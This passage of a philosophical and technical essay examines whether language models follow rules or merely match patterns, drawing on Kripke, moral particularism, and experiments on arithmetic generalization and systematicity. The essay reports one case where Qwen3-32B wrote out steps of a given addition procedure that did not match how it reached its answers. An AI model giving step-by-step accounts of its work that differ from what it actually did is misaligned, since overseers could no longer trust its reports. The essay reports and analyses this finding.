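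John McDowell thinks the sceptic mistakenly assumes that understanding a rule means interpreting it. Every interpretation could itself be interpreted in another way, so the interpreting would never end. On his view, someone brought up in the practice of adding simply adds, without interpreting the rule first. Kripke had considered treating meaning as a basic fact of this kind and called the move desperate, since it leaves that fact mysterious. McDowell's account also does little to distinguish rule-followers from pattern matchers, because both do without further thought what training has made natural.

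The sceptic's argument doesn't depend on what the rule-follower is made of. If seeing only finitely many sums meant that a model couldn't really have learned addition, then no schoolchild could have learned it either. But the community answer suggests where a difference might lie. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, an unchanging record of judgements about fixed cases.

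That is true of a model during a test, but also of a pupil during an exam. Outside the test, developers correct models through fine-tuning, and users correct them in conversation. People expect a child corrected on Monday to remember on Tuesday, and they complain if the child doesn't. A model often lacks that continuity. It may accept a correction in one conversation and repeat the mistake in the next, unless somebody saves the correction or trains the model on it. So models and people may well differ in whether they are held to correction, but that difference depends on how people build and use the system, and they could change it.

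### Sums longer than the training examples

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's problem to how language models are tested. They argue that if success on a finite set of cases doesn't establish which rule a model has learned, a high score on held-out questions shouldn't count as enough evidence that it follows a principle. They trained several small language models on 50,000 addition problems each, with numbers up to a fixed length, and then tested them on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

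| Model and method | Longest number in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, added number features | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
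| Qwen3-0.6B, column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The added features directly encoded each number's value and gave the model extra training on things like carries. The column positions marked which digits belong together, units with units and tens with tens. Each method helped but did not remove the collapse.

The models may have learned a different rule, or they may have learned the right one but been unable to carry it out. Barman and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They argue that a system with the right rule would still work on longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually as memory and precision ran out. A simple calculation gives this some support. If Lucie-7B's few mistakes were independent slips in single columns, its accuracy of 98.6% on numbers of up to 30 digits would imply about 97 or 98% on numbers of 34 digits. Its actual accuracy was about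 2%, so something other than occasional slips goes wrong just past the training length.

A model that fails on longer sums may be able to add but unable to line up the columns, because it has never met a digit in the thirty-first place. A person might have the same trouble adding two very long numbers written in a crooked line. Giving Qwen3-0.6B the column positions raised its accuracy on the longest sums from 0% to 34.2%, even though the positions contain no information about how to add or carry. This suggests that part of the original failure lay in reading the numbers, though Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate reading from adding. They also found that a model's internal state can contain information about the answer that the model doesn't use. In a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained with the added features, a simple statistical method could recover the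 last digit of the sum from the internal state 84.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, but accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed.

A different experiment gives better evidence against the idea that the models had the right rule and merely ran out of capacity. The researchers gave larger models an explicit procedure (add the last digits and the carry, write down the result, remove those digits, repeat) and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. For 55900 + 40560, it removed the digits properly, wrote a zero at every step, and then gave the correct answer, 96460, although its final step would have given 100000. Five-digit addition is not demanding for this model, and here it found the correct sum without following the procedure it was given.

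#### Forming a rule and applying it

Barman and colleagues also separated forming an abstract rule from applying it. They took 214 school word problems, such as one where Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. Each had a partner with a different story and different numbers but the same structure, like a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17. The model had to do three things:

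- solve the second problem directly
- write a formula for the first, here (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*
- use its own formula to solve the second, which gives $3,485

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored about equally well when solving problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%, but they differed on the last task. Qwen3-32B solved 86.9% of problems through its formula, while Qwen3-8B solved only 72.0%. A benchmark that counted final answers would have missed this difference. The result doesn't show that Qwen3-8B was only matching patterns when it solved problems directly, since many children can work out what Janet earns before they can write the formula.

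When the researchers used numbers of up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5% on the formula task, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although Llama still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. The more likely explanation is that the models had trouble carrying out the calculation. Qwen3-32B did hardly better (45.3%) when the same numbers were already labelled and it could use any method, so the formula wasn't what held it back. The models also had no calculator, and most people would do no better with 13-digit numbers in their heads. The researchers had also switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning.

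These tests are more informative than a single score, but Kripke's problem still applies because they are finite. If a model passed all of them, its answers would fit countless quus-like functions. Even the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* contains a minus sign that the sceptic could reinterpret. But a test can rule out particular rivals that somebody has reason to take seriously, such as "adds correctly up to 30 digits". To find out whether errors come from a different rule or from poor execution, a tester can supply help that doesn't reveal the rule, such as squared paper or column labels, and see whether the errors go away.

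### Moral judgement without a formula

A tester can mark answers in addition because everyone agrees on how it should continue, but nobody has a comparable formula for "cruel" or "right". Moral generalists still think that moral judgement depends on principles, while moral particularists deny it. If the particularists are correct, a good person's moral competence doesn't consist in following principles, and not following them doesn't by itself make a machine deficient.

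McDowell argued in 1979 that a virtuous person knows what to do on each occasion "by being a certain kind of person", one who sees situations in a distinctive way, and not by applying universal principles. One argument for this view, which draws on Wittgenstein, is that if even the ability to continue a series of numbers can't be fully explained by a rule in the head, there is little reason to expect a set of principles to capture kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out the awkward consequence that this argument applies wherever people use concepts, and so gives morality no special status. A follower of Kant could happily accept that moral principles are no worse off than the laws of logic.

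In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy bases his argument on the claim that a feature can count in favour of something in one case and against it in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Likewise, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it if the point is to protest against the law. Dancy calls this the holism of reasons, and thinks moral reasons work the same way.

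Holism alone doesn't show that moral competence can't be codified. The drug example is itself close to a principle: if something looks red, trust that it is red unless you have taken the drug. Generalists reply that the exceptions may follow rules too. Particularists answer that exceptions to the exceptions keep turning up, and that nothing guarantees that the list of them is finite.

#### The argument from patterns

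In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object to particularism. They start from how our moral verdicts change as we learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We learn that breaking it saved a life and change our minds, then learn that many more people died as a result and change them back. Anyone who has learned the word "right" can make such judgements about acts they have never come across before, even though they learned the word from finitely many examples. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, the examples would give a learner nothing to carry over to the next case. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that some pattern must connect the right acts.

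Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every act, such as whether it breaks a promise and whether it saves a life. That allows 1,024 kinds of act. A learner who has heard the verdict on 100 of them can still fill in the other 924 in 2⁹²⁴ ways, and any given new act counts as right in exactly half of them. Without some assumption about how cases are related, the hundred examples give no information about the next one. This is the quus problem, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith use it to argue that a pattern exists, whereas the sceptic uses it to argue that no fact determines which pattern is being followed.

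Nearly everyone accepts that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. This implies that some gigantic list pairs every possible description of an act with a verdict. Both sides agree that such a list isn't a principle. It would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing, and nobody could learn it from a sample, so particularists can't avoid the argument by pointing out that moral verdicts depend on the facts.

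In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argues that it is unsound to infer from the fact that people learn by examples that the examples share a common element. His encyclopedia entry compares this with learning the word "and". Competent speakers understand "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and an angry "And what do you think you are doing?" They know a range of contributions the word can make, but these share no core meaning. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows the sorts of difference it can make and can recognize a new one.

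The comparison shows that a learner can manage without a single common element, but the learner may still need some pattern. People mostly agree about what a new use of "and" means, and something must explain that agreement. The construction grammar that Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas borrow from Goldberg would describe these uses as a set of separate patterns. Dancy has also suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without principles. Marcello Guarini built simple networks that classify moral cases, and in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* he uses them to raise doubts about that suggestion. A more general reason for doubt is that a trained network contains finitely many numbers, which determine its verdict on every case it can take in. The network is therefore a finite description of how to sort cases, even if no one could extract a principle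 from it.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "pattern". For Jackson, Pettit and Smith, a pattern is whatever right acts have in common, in non-moral terms, that lets a learner go from old cases to new ones. It may be very complicated, and the learner may be unable to state it. Particularists deny that the cases have a "shape", as *Shapelessness and predication* puts it, and Dancy's examples suggest that he means a fixed set of features that play the same role in every case. A loose family of overlapping resemblances could lack a shape in this sense and still be a pattern in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's. On either view, people can judge well without being able to state a principle, so a model's failure to state one isn't evidence that it judges badly.

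Philosophers still disagree about cases unlike any the judge has met. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend generalism, argue that anyone who judges reliably across the full range of new situations must be responding to a finite number of considerations that interact in regular ways. Some of their critics reply that nobody is that reliable, and that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can fail in novel circumstances. If they are right, a wise person may have something in common with the models that add well up to 30 digits.

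## Attempts to define where pattern matching ends and rules begin

To test whether people use rules, an experimenter needs a working definition of when to attribute a judgement to a rule and when to attribute it to resemblance, even though philosophers haven't agreed on what makes a rule the one somebody is following. Psychologists have proposed several. More recently, Chang and colleagues complained that there was no precise definition and proposed a mathematical one for neural networks. The questions from the library apply to each proposal: whether it picks out two different things, whether those two things cover every case, and whether anyone could tell them apart from the outside.

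### Eight signs of a rule

In 1992 the psychologists Edward Smith, Christopher Langston and Richard Nisbett challenged the view that abstract rules play little or no part in human reasoning. They proposed eight signs that somebody is using a rule:

- People do as well with unfamiliar material as with familiar material.
- They do as well with abstract material as with concrete material.
- Early in learning they apply the rule to exceptions, like a child who says "goed".
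- Problems get harder as they require more rules.
- Using a rule on one problem makes it easier to use on the next.
- People mention the rule, or parts of it, when they think aloud.
- Practice on an abstract version of the rule helps with specific problems.
- Practice on problems from another subject helps as much as practice on the same subject, provided the rule is the same.

They argued that people use several rules by this standard. One was modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Others concerned permissions and obligations, causes, and the fact that large samples are more reliable than small ones. But people who solve the card puzzle about beer and not the one about vowels don't show the first two signs, at least for a general rule about "if".

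Hahn and Chater reviewed many of these signs and found that most also fit a learner who goes by resemblance. For example, solving one card puzzle about permission makes the next one easier, even when the wording changes. People might be applying a rule about permission, or they might store each puzzle under an abstract label like "permission" and retrieve it when a new puzzle has the same label. What people say while thinking aloud is useful evidence only if it agrees with other measures, since they sometimes report rules they evidently didn't follow. A program that only stores examples can also produce errors like "goed".

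A system can also show signs of both pattern matching and rule following. The psychologist Steven Sloman divided thought into an associative system and a rule-based one, and treated balancing many soft constraints as a mark of the associative system. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) objected that Bayesian networks fit both categories. These are programs that store statements together with the probabilities linking them, and work out how likely each statement is given the evidence. They are associative because they balance many soft constraints, but they are also rule-based because their statements are symbols and they explicitly follow the rules of probability.

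The eight signs are useful evidence of rule-following, and several of them together can make a good case for it. But they don't define a rule, and a system that only matches by similarity could show most of them if its measure of similarity were abstract enough.

### Strict and partial matching

Hahn and Chater tried to say what the difference consists in. They started with an argument that there isn't one. Take any rule R that gives a verdict on each item, and define the distance between two items like this:

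D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 otherwise

Under the library rule, a sandwich and an apple are at distance 0 because the rule forbids both, while a sandwich and an umbrella are at distance 1. A learner who uses this distance to find the nearest remembered item and copies its verdict will follow the rule perfectly, so rule-following looks like a kind of similarity. Judging similarity also looks like a kind of rule-following, because any procedure for measuring similarity is a rule for computing a number.

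They answer the first half by saying that D isn't a measure of similarity in any ordinary sense. Similarity comes in degrees, depends on shared properties and is greatest when two things are identical. D has no degrees, and it makes a sandwich as close to an apple as to an exact copy of the sandwich. This also bears on the reply that people who apply rules are only completing very abstract patterns. If "same pattern" just means "same verdict under the rule", the pattern is defined by the rule.

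Their own definition concerns how a system matches a new item with what it has stored. Matching can be strict, so that the item either meets a condition or doesn't, or partial, so that it fits to some degree. And the stored knowledge can be more abstract than the description of the new item, or equally specific. That gives four combinations, shown here with the library rule:

| | Stored knowledge is more abstract | Stored knowledge is equally specific |
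|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | A rule: "if it is food, refuse it" | A memory bank: the list-keeper |
| Partial matching | A summary of typical food, where an item has to fit most of it | Similarity: the look-matcher comparing the wax apple with a remembered apple |

A rule is abstract only relative to the items it applies to, so it can be full of detail as long as the descriptions of new items contain even more. A similarity judgement can also compare two highly abstract things, such as the structures of two legal cases. The same piece of knowledge can serve as a rule or as a basis for comparison. "The librarian refuses sandwiches" works as a rule when the next visitor has a sandwich, and as a basis for comparison when the visitor has a burrito.

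By this definition, the purpose-tracker is a rule-user if it asks whether each item could stain books or attract pests and treats the answer as yes or no. The literal reader, who goes by the word "food", belongs in the same corner of the table, though the two disagree about the sealed sandwich and the paint. Even the look-matcher would move there if it stopped comparing items with remembered apples and adopted the condition "refuse whatever looks like food", though it would still refuse the wax apple. The definition therefore separates two ways of using stored knowledge but does not separate good reasons from superficial ones. Someone can follow a rule in this sense without grasping any principle behind it.

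Under this definition, the "two out of three" rule for builders and diggers counts as a rule if the person stores the condition "at least two of these three" and checks whether the animal meets it. If the person compares the animal with a stored ideal builder, they are using similarity. A very simple neural network could do neither and still sort every animal the same way.

Hahn and Chater argue that even when a rule-user and a learner who remembers cases reach the same verdicts, they differ in how they learn, how easily they change and how they behave when something goes wrong. If the library announces that dried fruit is now allowed, the rule-user can change one condition, while a learner who has only remembered cases needs new cases. Their memory errors should also differ. Someone who misremembers "no food" as "no drink" will get nearly every sandwich wrong, while someone who misremembers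 what happened to one pear will go wrong only with pears and similar things. Hahn and Chater knew of nobody who had tried to use this contrast in an experiment.

One result they do consider strong comes from tasks where people learn to press a button longer for larger shapes. When shown a shape larger than any in training, people press longer than they did in training. A learner who copied the nearest remembered case would only repeat the longest press from training. This is good evidence against simple similarity, but it doesn't prove that people use a rule, because a network with one input and one output could learn to do the same.

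Neural networks are hard to classify under this definition. They are usually trained by back-propagation, a method for working out how to adjust each of a network's numbers after an error. Hahn and Chater argue that ordinary networks trained this way neither follow rules nor compute similarity, because they don't match the input with anything stored. They keep no past inputs, and they use their numbers to process the input without comparing it with them. Similar inputs do tend to give similar outputs, but this doesn't require the network to compare inputs, just as similar rocks make similar splashes without the water comparing the rocks.

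Developers also train language models by back-propagation, so the definition, taken literally, implies that these models neither "merely match patterns" nor follow rules. That conclusion may not carry over from the small networks of the 1990s, because a much larger network could build internal representations that function as stored rules or cases. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it does.

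Hahn and Chater's two processes are distinct but far from exhaustive, and they are hard to tell apart in practice. Any prediction depends on which rule or similarities the experimenter assumes a person is using, so no single test can decide between the two kinds of theory, although several kinds of evidence together might. Hahn and Chater also doubted that either kind of theory could explain human thought alone. They gave the example of law, which combines statutes with comparison to earlier cases.

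### Rules as similarity on a few features

Emmanuel Pothos, another psychologist, proposed in 2005 that there is no sharp line between rules and pattern matching. Pothos sees both as similarity judgements that differ in how many of the relevant features count. We call a judgement rule-based when a small share of those features determines it, and we call it overall similarity when most of them count about equally. Many judgements fall somewhere in between, and neither name fits them.

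A toy calculation shows how one can turn into the other. Suppose an attendant describes items by five features: edibility, shape, colour, size and shine. The wax apple matches a real apple on every feature except edibility. Let the similarity of two items be the sum of the weights of the features they share, with the weights adding up to 1:

| Weight on edibility | Weight on each other feature | Similarity of wax apple to real apple |
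|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row the attendant behaves like the look-matcher, and in the bottom row like someone applying the rule "no food". The weights can change from one to the other as gradually as we like, and no point along the way marks a boundary between them.

This view explains why judgements by rule tend to feel more certain, since checking whether something is red leaves less room for doubt than checking everything that makes something a telephone. It also explains why people who knew the rule for builders and diggers were still misled by old examples. On this view, they gave most of the weight to the features in the rule but still gave some to the rest.

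However, some rules have many conditions. A pilot who may take off only if all forty items on a checklist are in order is clearly following a rule, and every item counts equally. The number of features also depends on how we describe things, which is the same problem we saw with "green" and "grue". "Edible" is one feature in the calculation above, but we could split it into "safe to swallow", "nourishing" and "made for eating", and the same judgement would then look less like a rule.

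Ulrike Hahn objected that Pothos had defined a rule by a consequence of using one. People who use a rule often rely on few features because the rule excludes the others. But an attendant in a dark hallway who can make out only the shapes of things also judges by one feature, without having adopted a rule about shapes. Earlier researchers specified what kind of representation or process would count as a rule, then asked what behaviour it would produce. If the distinction is defined only by the pattern in the behaviour, we can no longer ask what caused that pattern.

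In *Rules and similarity*, Hampton (2005) rejected the dichotomy for a different reason. Hampton would reserve the word "rule" for rules that people can state and that guide what they do, such as a school rule or "i before e except after c". Otherwise any regular behaviour would count, even water flowing downhill, though water has no representation of a rule. By this standard, most people don't follow rules when they speak their native language, because they can't state the rules.

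Hampton argues that even explicit rules rely on similarity, because somebody has to decide whether a case meets the condition. A person told to sort red and orange blocks into separate piles has to judge whether the in-between ones are closer to red or to orange. Artificial worlds like chess are an exception, since it is always clear whether a piece is a bishop. The librarian, however, has to judge whether chewing gum and cough sweets count as food. Hahn and Chater could answer that the matching is still strict once the librarian has decided that gum is food. That seems right, but the librarian then has to do most of the difficult work before applying the rule.

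A language model can meet one part of Hampton's two-part test without meeting the other. It can usually state the library rule, but the stated rule may not influence its verdict, just as the model that got most of its sums right did not correctly carry out the procedure it had been told to use. The same problem arises with people, and Hampton finds it an interesting question whether a person's stated rule causes the behaviour or only justifies it afterwards.

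Arthur Markman and colleagues agreed that the distinction between rules and similarity had serious problems, but thought that redefining the two words wouldn't help. They called for research into the representations and processes behind the judgements that people describe in these terms. This is sensible advice, though it means giving up, for the time being, on a general way to separate rules from similarity. Such research was very difficult to do on human minds in 2005 and is now somewhat easier to do on artificial networks.

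### A definition based on what the learner has seen

Chang and colleagues define pattern matching using only the examples in the learner's training data. They ask which new cases someone could reach from those examples by swapping parts that have behaved alike. Their definition doesn't refer to minds, representations or features.

Their definition applies to tasks where the input is a sequence of tokens of fixed length and the output is a single token. Pick some of the positions in the sequence, and take two fragments, *a* and *a′*, that can fill them. A shared context is a way of filling the remaining positions that the learner has seen with both fragments. The two fragments are *functionally k-equivalent* if:

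1. the learner has seen them in at least *k* shared contexts, and
2. they gave the same output in every shared context.

The *k-coverage* of the training data is the set of all inputs you can reach from a training input by swapping equivalent fragments one at a time, even if the learner hasn't seen the inputs along the way. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization through these swaps, so it can't extend to inputs outside the k-coverage.

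Here is a small example. Each input consists of an item, a container and a room, and the learner has seen three cases:

| Item | Container | Room | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | mug | reading room | refuse |
| paint | tray | reading room | refuse |
| soup | mug | workshop | admit |

With *k* = 1, the learner can work out the verdict for paint in a tray in the workshop. "Soup, mug" and "paint, tray" share one context, the reading room, and had the same verdict there, so they are 1-equivalent. Replacing "soup, mug" with "paint, tray" in the third case gives "paint, tray, workshop". This input is therefore covered, and the learner can carry over the verdict "admit".

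No other swap adds to coverage. "Reading room" and "workshop" can't be swapped because their verdicts differ in a context they share, "soup, mug". "Soup" and "paint" can't be swapped on their own because they share no context, since the learner never saw them in the same container. Two items, two containers and two rooms make eight possible inputs. Coverage includes the three the learner has seen and one new one. It excludes the other four, which have soup in a tray or paint in a mug.

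If we require two shared contexts (*k* = 2), coverage shrinks to the three cases in the table. If the learner then sees both "soup, mug" and "paint, tray" refused in the lobby, those pairs have two shared contexts, and paint in a tray in the workshop is covered again. A higher *k* protects against coincidence. The library might refuse soup in the reading room because it spills and paint because it smells, so the two refusals there would be weak evidence about the workshop.

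In Chang and colleagues' sense, things share a pattern when they have behaved the same, however different they look. Soup in a mug and paint in a tray count as the same, and a learner who groups things this way is well on the way to a category such as "can spill". A perfect pattern matcher of this kind would ignore the difference between the two. Studdiford and Lupyan, by contrast, used "pattern matching" to mean that irrelevant details sway the answer.

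#### Tests on small networks

Chang and colleagues then trained networks on larger tasks of this kind. In the main one, a table turns the first two tokens into a hidden intermediate token, and another table turns that token and the third one into the output:

output = f₂( f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃ )

They filled in both tables at random, mostly using 50 different tokens. This removed other regularities that a network might use, such as an operation giving the same result when its inputs are swapped. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, starting from random weights and using only examples of the task.

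On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the network trained. This is weaker support for the definition than it seems, because these inputs relied on a random table entry that the network had never seen in use. No learner could have worked out those entries, not even a person who fully understood how the task was built.

The results inside coverage are more informative. With 5,000 training examples, every test input that combined familiar steps in a new way was already covered at *k* = 1, so the network should have got them all right if one shared context were enough. But even with 10,000 examples and 50,000 passes through them, it learned inputs with many shared contexts much faster than those with few. Some caution about a single shared context is reasonable, because two pairs that lead to different intermediate tokens will still agree by chance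 in any one context about 1 time in 50, but in two contexts only about 1 time in 2,500.

The definition also gives an estimate of how much data a pattern matcher needs. If there are *n* different tokens and the learner requires *k* shared contexts, Chang and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to cover every new combination of familiar steps grows roughly as

N ∼ n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

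The exponent is 2 for *k* = 1, 2.25 for *k* = 2, and approaches 2.5 as *k* grows. The measured exponent was 2.26 for the standard network, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples. Networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers gave 2.13 and 2.28, so the much larger network didn't need noticeably less data. The agreement with the theory is encouraging, but the test wasn't very severe, since anything from 2 to 2.5 would have fitted. The claim that size makes no difference is shakier for another task, which had four input tokens, because the exponent fell from 2.47 in the smallest network to 2.17 in the largest.

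#### When one token matters twice

The networks had much more trouble when the second token affected the output both directly and through the intermediate token. In the library, this would happen if the container helped decide whether something could spill and some rooms also banned certain containers. Soup in a mug and paint in a tray might be equally likely to spill, but the workshop might ban trays. The learner can then safely swap two pairs only if they have the same container.

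That leaves very little evidence, because with 50 tokens and a random table, each pair of tokens has about 50 others that lead to the same intermediate token, but on average only about one of those also has the same second token. Chang and colleagues found that the network failed to generalize fully even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps. The larger network did no better. After 36,000 passes the standard network reached 96%, but it had formed separate internal representations of the intermediate token for each value of the second token.

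Chang and colleagues describe this as a failure to form a unified representation. But if the second step is an arbitrary table that also depends on the second token, the final answers give a network no reason to treat the intermediate token as the same thing when the second token changes. This explanation fits their next experiment less well, because there they trained networks to write out the intermediate token before the answer, which exposed the networks to it directly. This greatly reduced the data needed for a three-step task, lowering the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, but the networks still fell short of perfect accuracy when one token mattered twice.

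### What the formal line separates

The training data and the value of *k* determine exactly which inputs fall within coverage. A researcher can compute this boundary before testing anything, and it is the same for any kind of network. None of the psychological definitions provides such a boundary. A learner that reliably gets inputs outside coverage right must be doing something other than swapping equivalent fragments.

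The test works in only one direction. Success inside coverage doesn't show that a learner is matching patterns, because a learner who understood the task perfectly would succeed there as well. And success outside coverage doesn't show that the learner has grasped a principle. Chang and colleagues name two other kinds of generalization that can go beyond it:

- *Function property-based generalization* uses a property that an operation has for all inputs. A learner who knows that order makes no difference to addition can get 5 + 3 from 3 + 5, and one who knows that the colour of a wrapper never matters can ignore a new colour.
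- *Shared-operator generalization* uses the same operation in different places. For example, someone adding long numbers can treat the thirty-first column just like the third.

They present this as a preliminary list and expect real tasks to involve a mixture. Both kinds are closer to what people usually mean by following a rule, since they depend on something general about the operation. But neither obviously covers a learner who is told *why* the library bans food and works out from that whether paint is banned too. The definition counts only examples of inputs and outputs as evidence, so it leaves out explanations.

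The precision also depends on tasks that Chang and colleagues built with fixed lengths, single-token answers and a complete record of the training data. They leave texts of varying length and more natural data to future work. Nobody can currently compute the coverage of a commercial language model's training text, let alone of everything a person has seen and heard. When such a model answers a surprising question correctly, we usually can't tell whether the question was within the coverage of its training text.

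The line also depends on the training data. If the learner in the example sees one more case, in which soup in a tray is refused in the reading room, then soup in a tray in the workshop falls within coverage at *k* = 1. The same question that previously required something beyond pattern matching can now be answered by pattern matching. Two networks with identical parameters, which would give the same answer to every possible input, could even fall on different sides of the line if they had learned from different examples.

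## Whether the difference lies in the internal mechanism

If a definition can classify two identical networks differently, it doesn't describe anything inside them. But many people who call a machine a mere pattern matcher are making a claim about how it works inside. They think two systems could give the same answers and still differ, because one works the answers out with rules and the other doesn't.

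Two calculators can give the same answers through different mechanisms. One adds column by column and carries, while the other looks up each sum in a stored table. If both accept numbers from 0 to 999, the table needs a million entries, and nobody could tell the calculators apart by their answers. For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would need 10²⁰ entries, far more than anyone could practically store. So getting a wide enough range of answers right is some evidence about how a system works.

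### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument that mechanism matters comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They criticized connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Today's language models descend from such networks.

They compared two machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The first, which they call Classical, writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes "P". The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the machine responds to that structure, so it can also infer "C" from "C and D". The second machine is a simple network in which a node that stands for "A and B" excites another that stands for "A". The first node has no parts, even though its label does. To infer "C"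 from "C and D", the network needs a separate connection, and it may not have one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that human minds must be like the first machine because human thought is systematic, meaning that a mind able to think "a relates to b" can also think "b relates to a". No native speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", though a person who learned English by memorizing a phrase book could easily have such gaps. A mind that builds thoughts from reusable parts is systematic because it can rearrange those parts, but if each thought were a separate node, systematicity would be a coincidence.

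Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a Classical machine needs representations with parts, and operations that respond to how the parts fit together. It needn't store explicit rules, they say, so the dispute isn't about whether the mind stores them. They also accept that a network could implement a Classical machine. That leaves connectionists with a dilemma, because networks without structured representations can't explain systematicity, and networks with them are just one way of building a symbol system. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

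Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that even perfectly systematic behaviour wouldn't settle the question. They imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who had memorized all four would behave systematically, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and not, say, three.

The list and the symbol system behave differently, however, once the speakers learn a new name, *c*. Speakers with the symbol system can immediately form five more sentences (aRc, cRa, bRc, cRb and cRc), while those with the list need five new entries. If we count lessons among the possible inputs, the two systems differ functionally after all.

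### A network that learned to combine words

Lake and Baroni (2023) argue in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that an ordinary network can meet the systematicity challenge with the right training. They first tested 25 people on an invented language. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" swapped whatever came before and after it. From a few examples, participants had to work out new combinations such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green. They got 80.7% right.

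The researchers trained the network on 100,000 tasks of this kind, each with its own randomly generated vocabulary and operations. They then froze its parameters, so it had to learn the test language from the examples alone. It got 82.4% right when they sampled from its possible answers, and the best version got everything right when they took its most likely answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. This resemblance is less impressive because the researchers had put such mistakes into its training at about the rate people made them.

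Goodale and Mascarenhas then took a version of the network trained only on correct answers and gave it more instructions in the same test language. It got 51 of 100 random instructions right under every assignment of words and colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. The choice of colours affected its accuracy, though it shouldn't have. On one instruction, the network was right 62% of the time when the word it had to use in a new way meant green, but only 16% when that word meant yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

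The network also had trouble with repetition. It was trained only on operations that produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a word for "repeat three times", but not one for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". Limited memory might explain the failure with nine, but not the failure with one. When the researchers trained a new network without any operations of length four, it couldn't reliably learn those either, although its training had included shorter and longer ones.

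The languages in the original test may also have been less new to the network than they seemed. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. In 179 of them, the combination of operations had already occurred in training with different labels. The network could have learned the combination during training and then only needed to work out what each word meant.

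People had got about a fifth of the original instructions wrong, and Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test them on the new ones. People might well get some of the longer ones wrong too, but it's hard to imagine someone who can learn "repeat three times" and can't learn "repeat once". Lake and Baroni had warned that their method wouldn't work on kinds of task the network hadn't been trained on, and reported a 100% error rate on benchmark tests with longer outputs or new sentence structures. Within those limits, such training seems to teach networks to recombine what they have learned. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network with similar training did well on combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

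All these failures showed up in the network's answers, so the network isn't an example of a system that behaves just like a rule-user and differs only on the inside.

### Roles and fillers

Other researchers have looked for structured representations directly. Inside a language model, each token corresponds to a series of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding a vector for each word, the total would be the same for "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks avoid this problem by pairing each word, which they call a filler, with its position in the structure, which they call a role. The general formula is

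E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

For the three-word sentence, this becomes

E = W(f_cats ⊗ r_subject + f_chase ⊗ r_verb + f_dogs ⊗ r_object) + b

Here *f* is a filler's vector, *r* is a role's vector, and ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first by every number in the second, which gives a grid. The formula adds the grids together, *W* rearranges the total into a vector of the right size, and *b* is a constant.

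Suppose the vector for "cats" is (2, 1), "chase" is (4, 0) and "dogs" is (1, 3). If the three roles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the multiplication simply puts each word in its own column:

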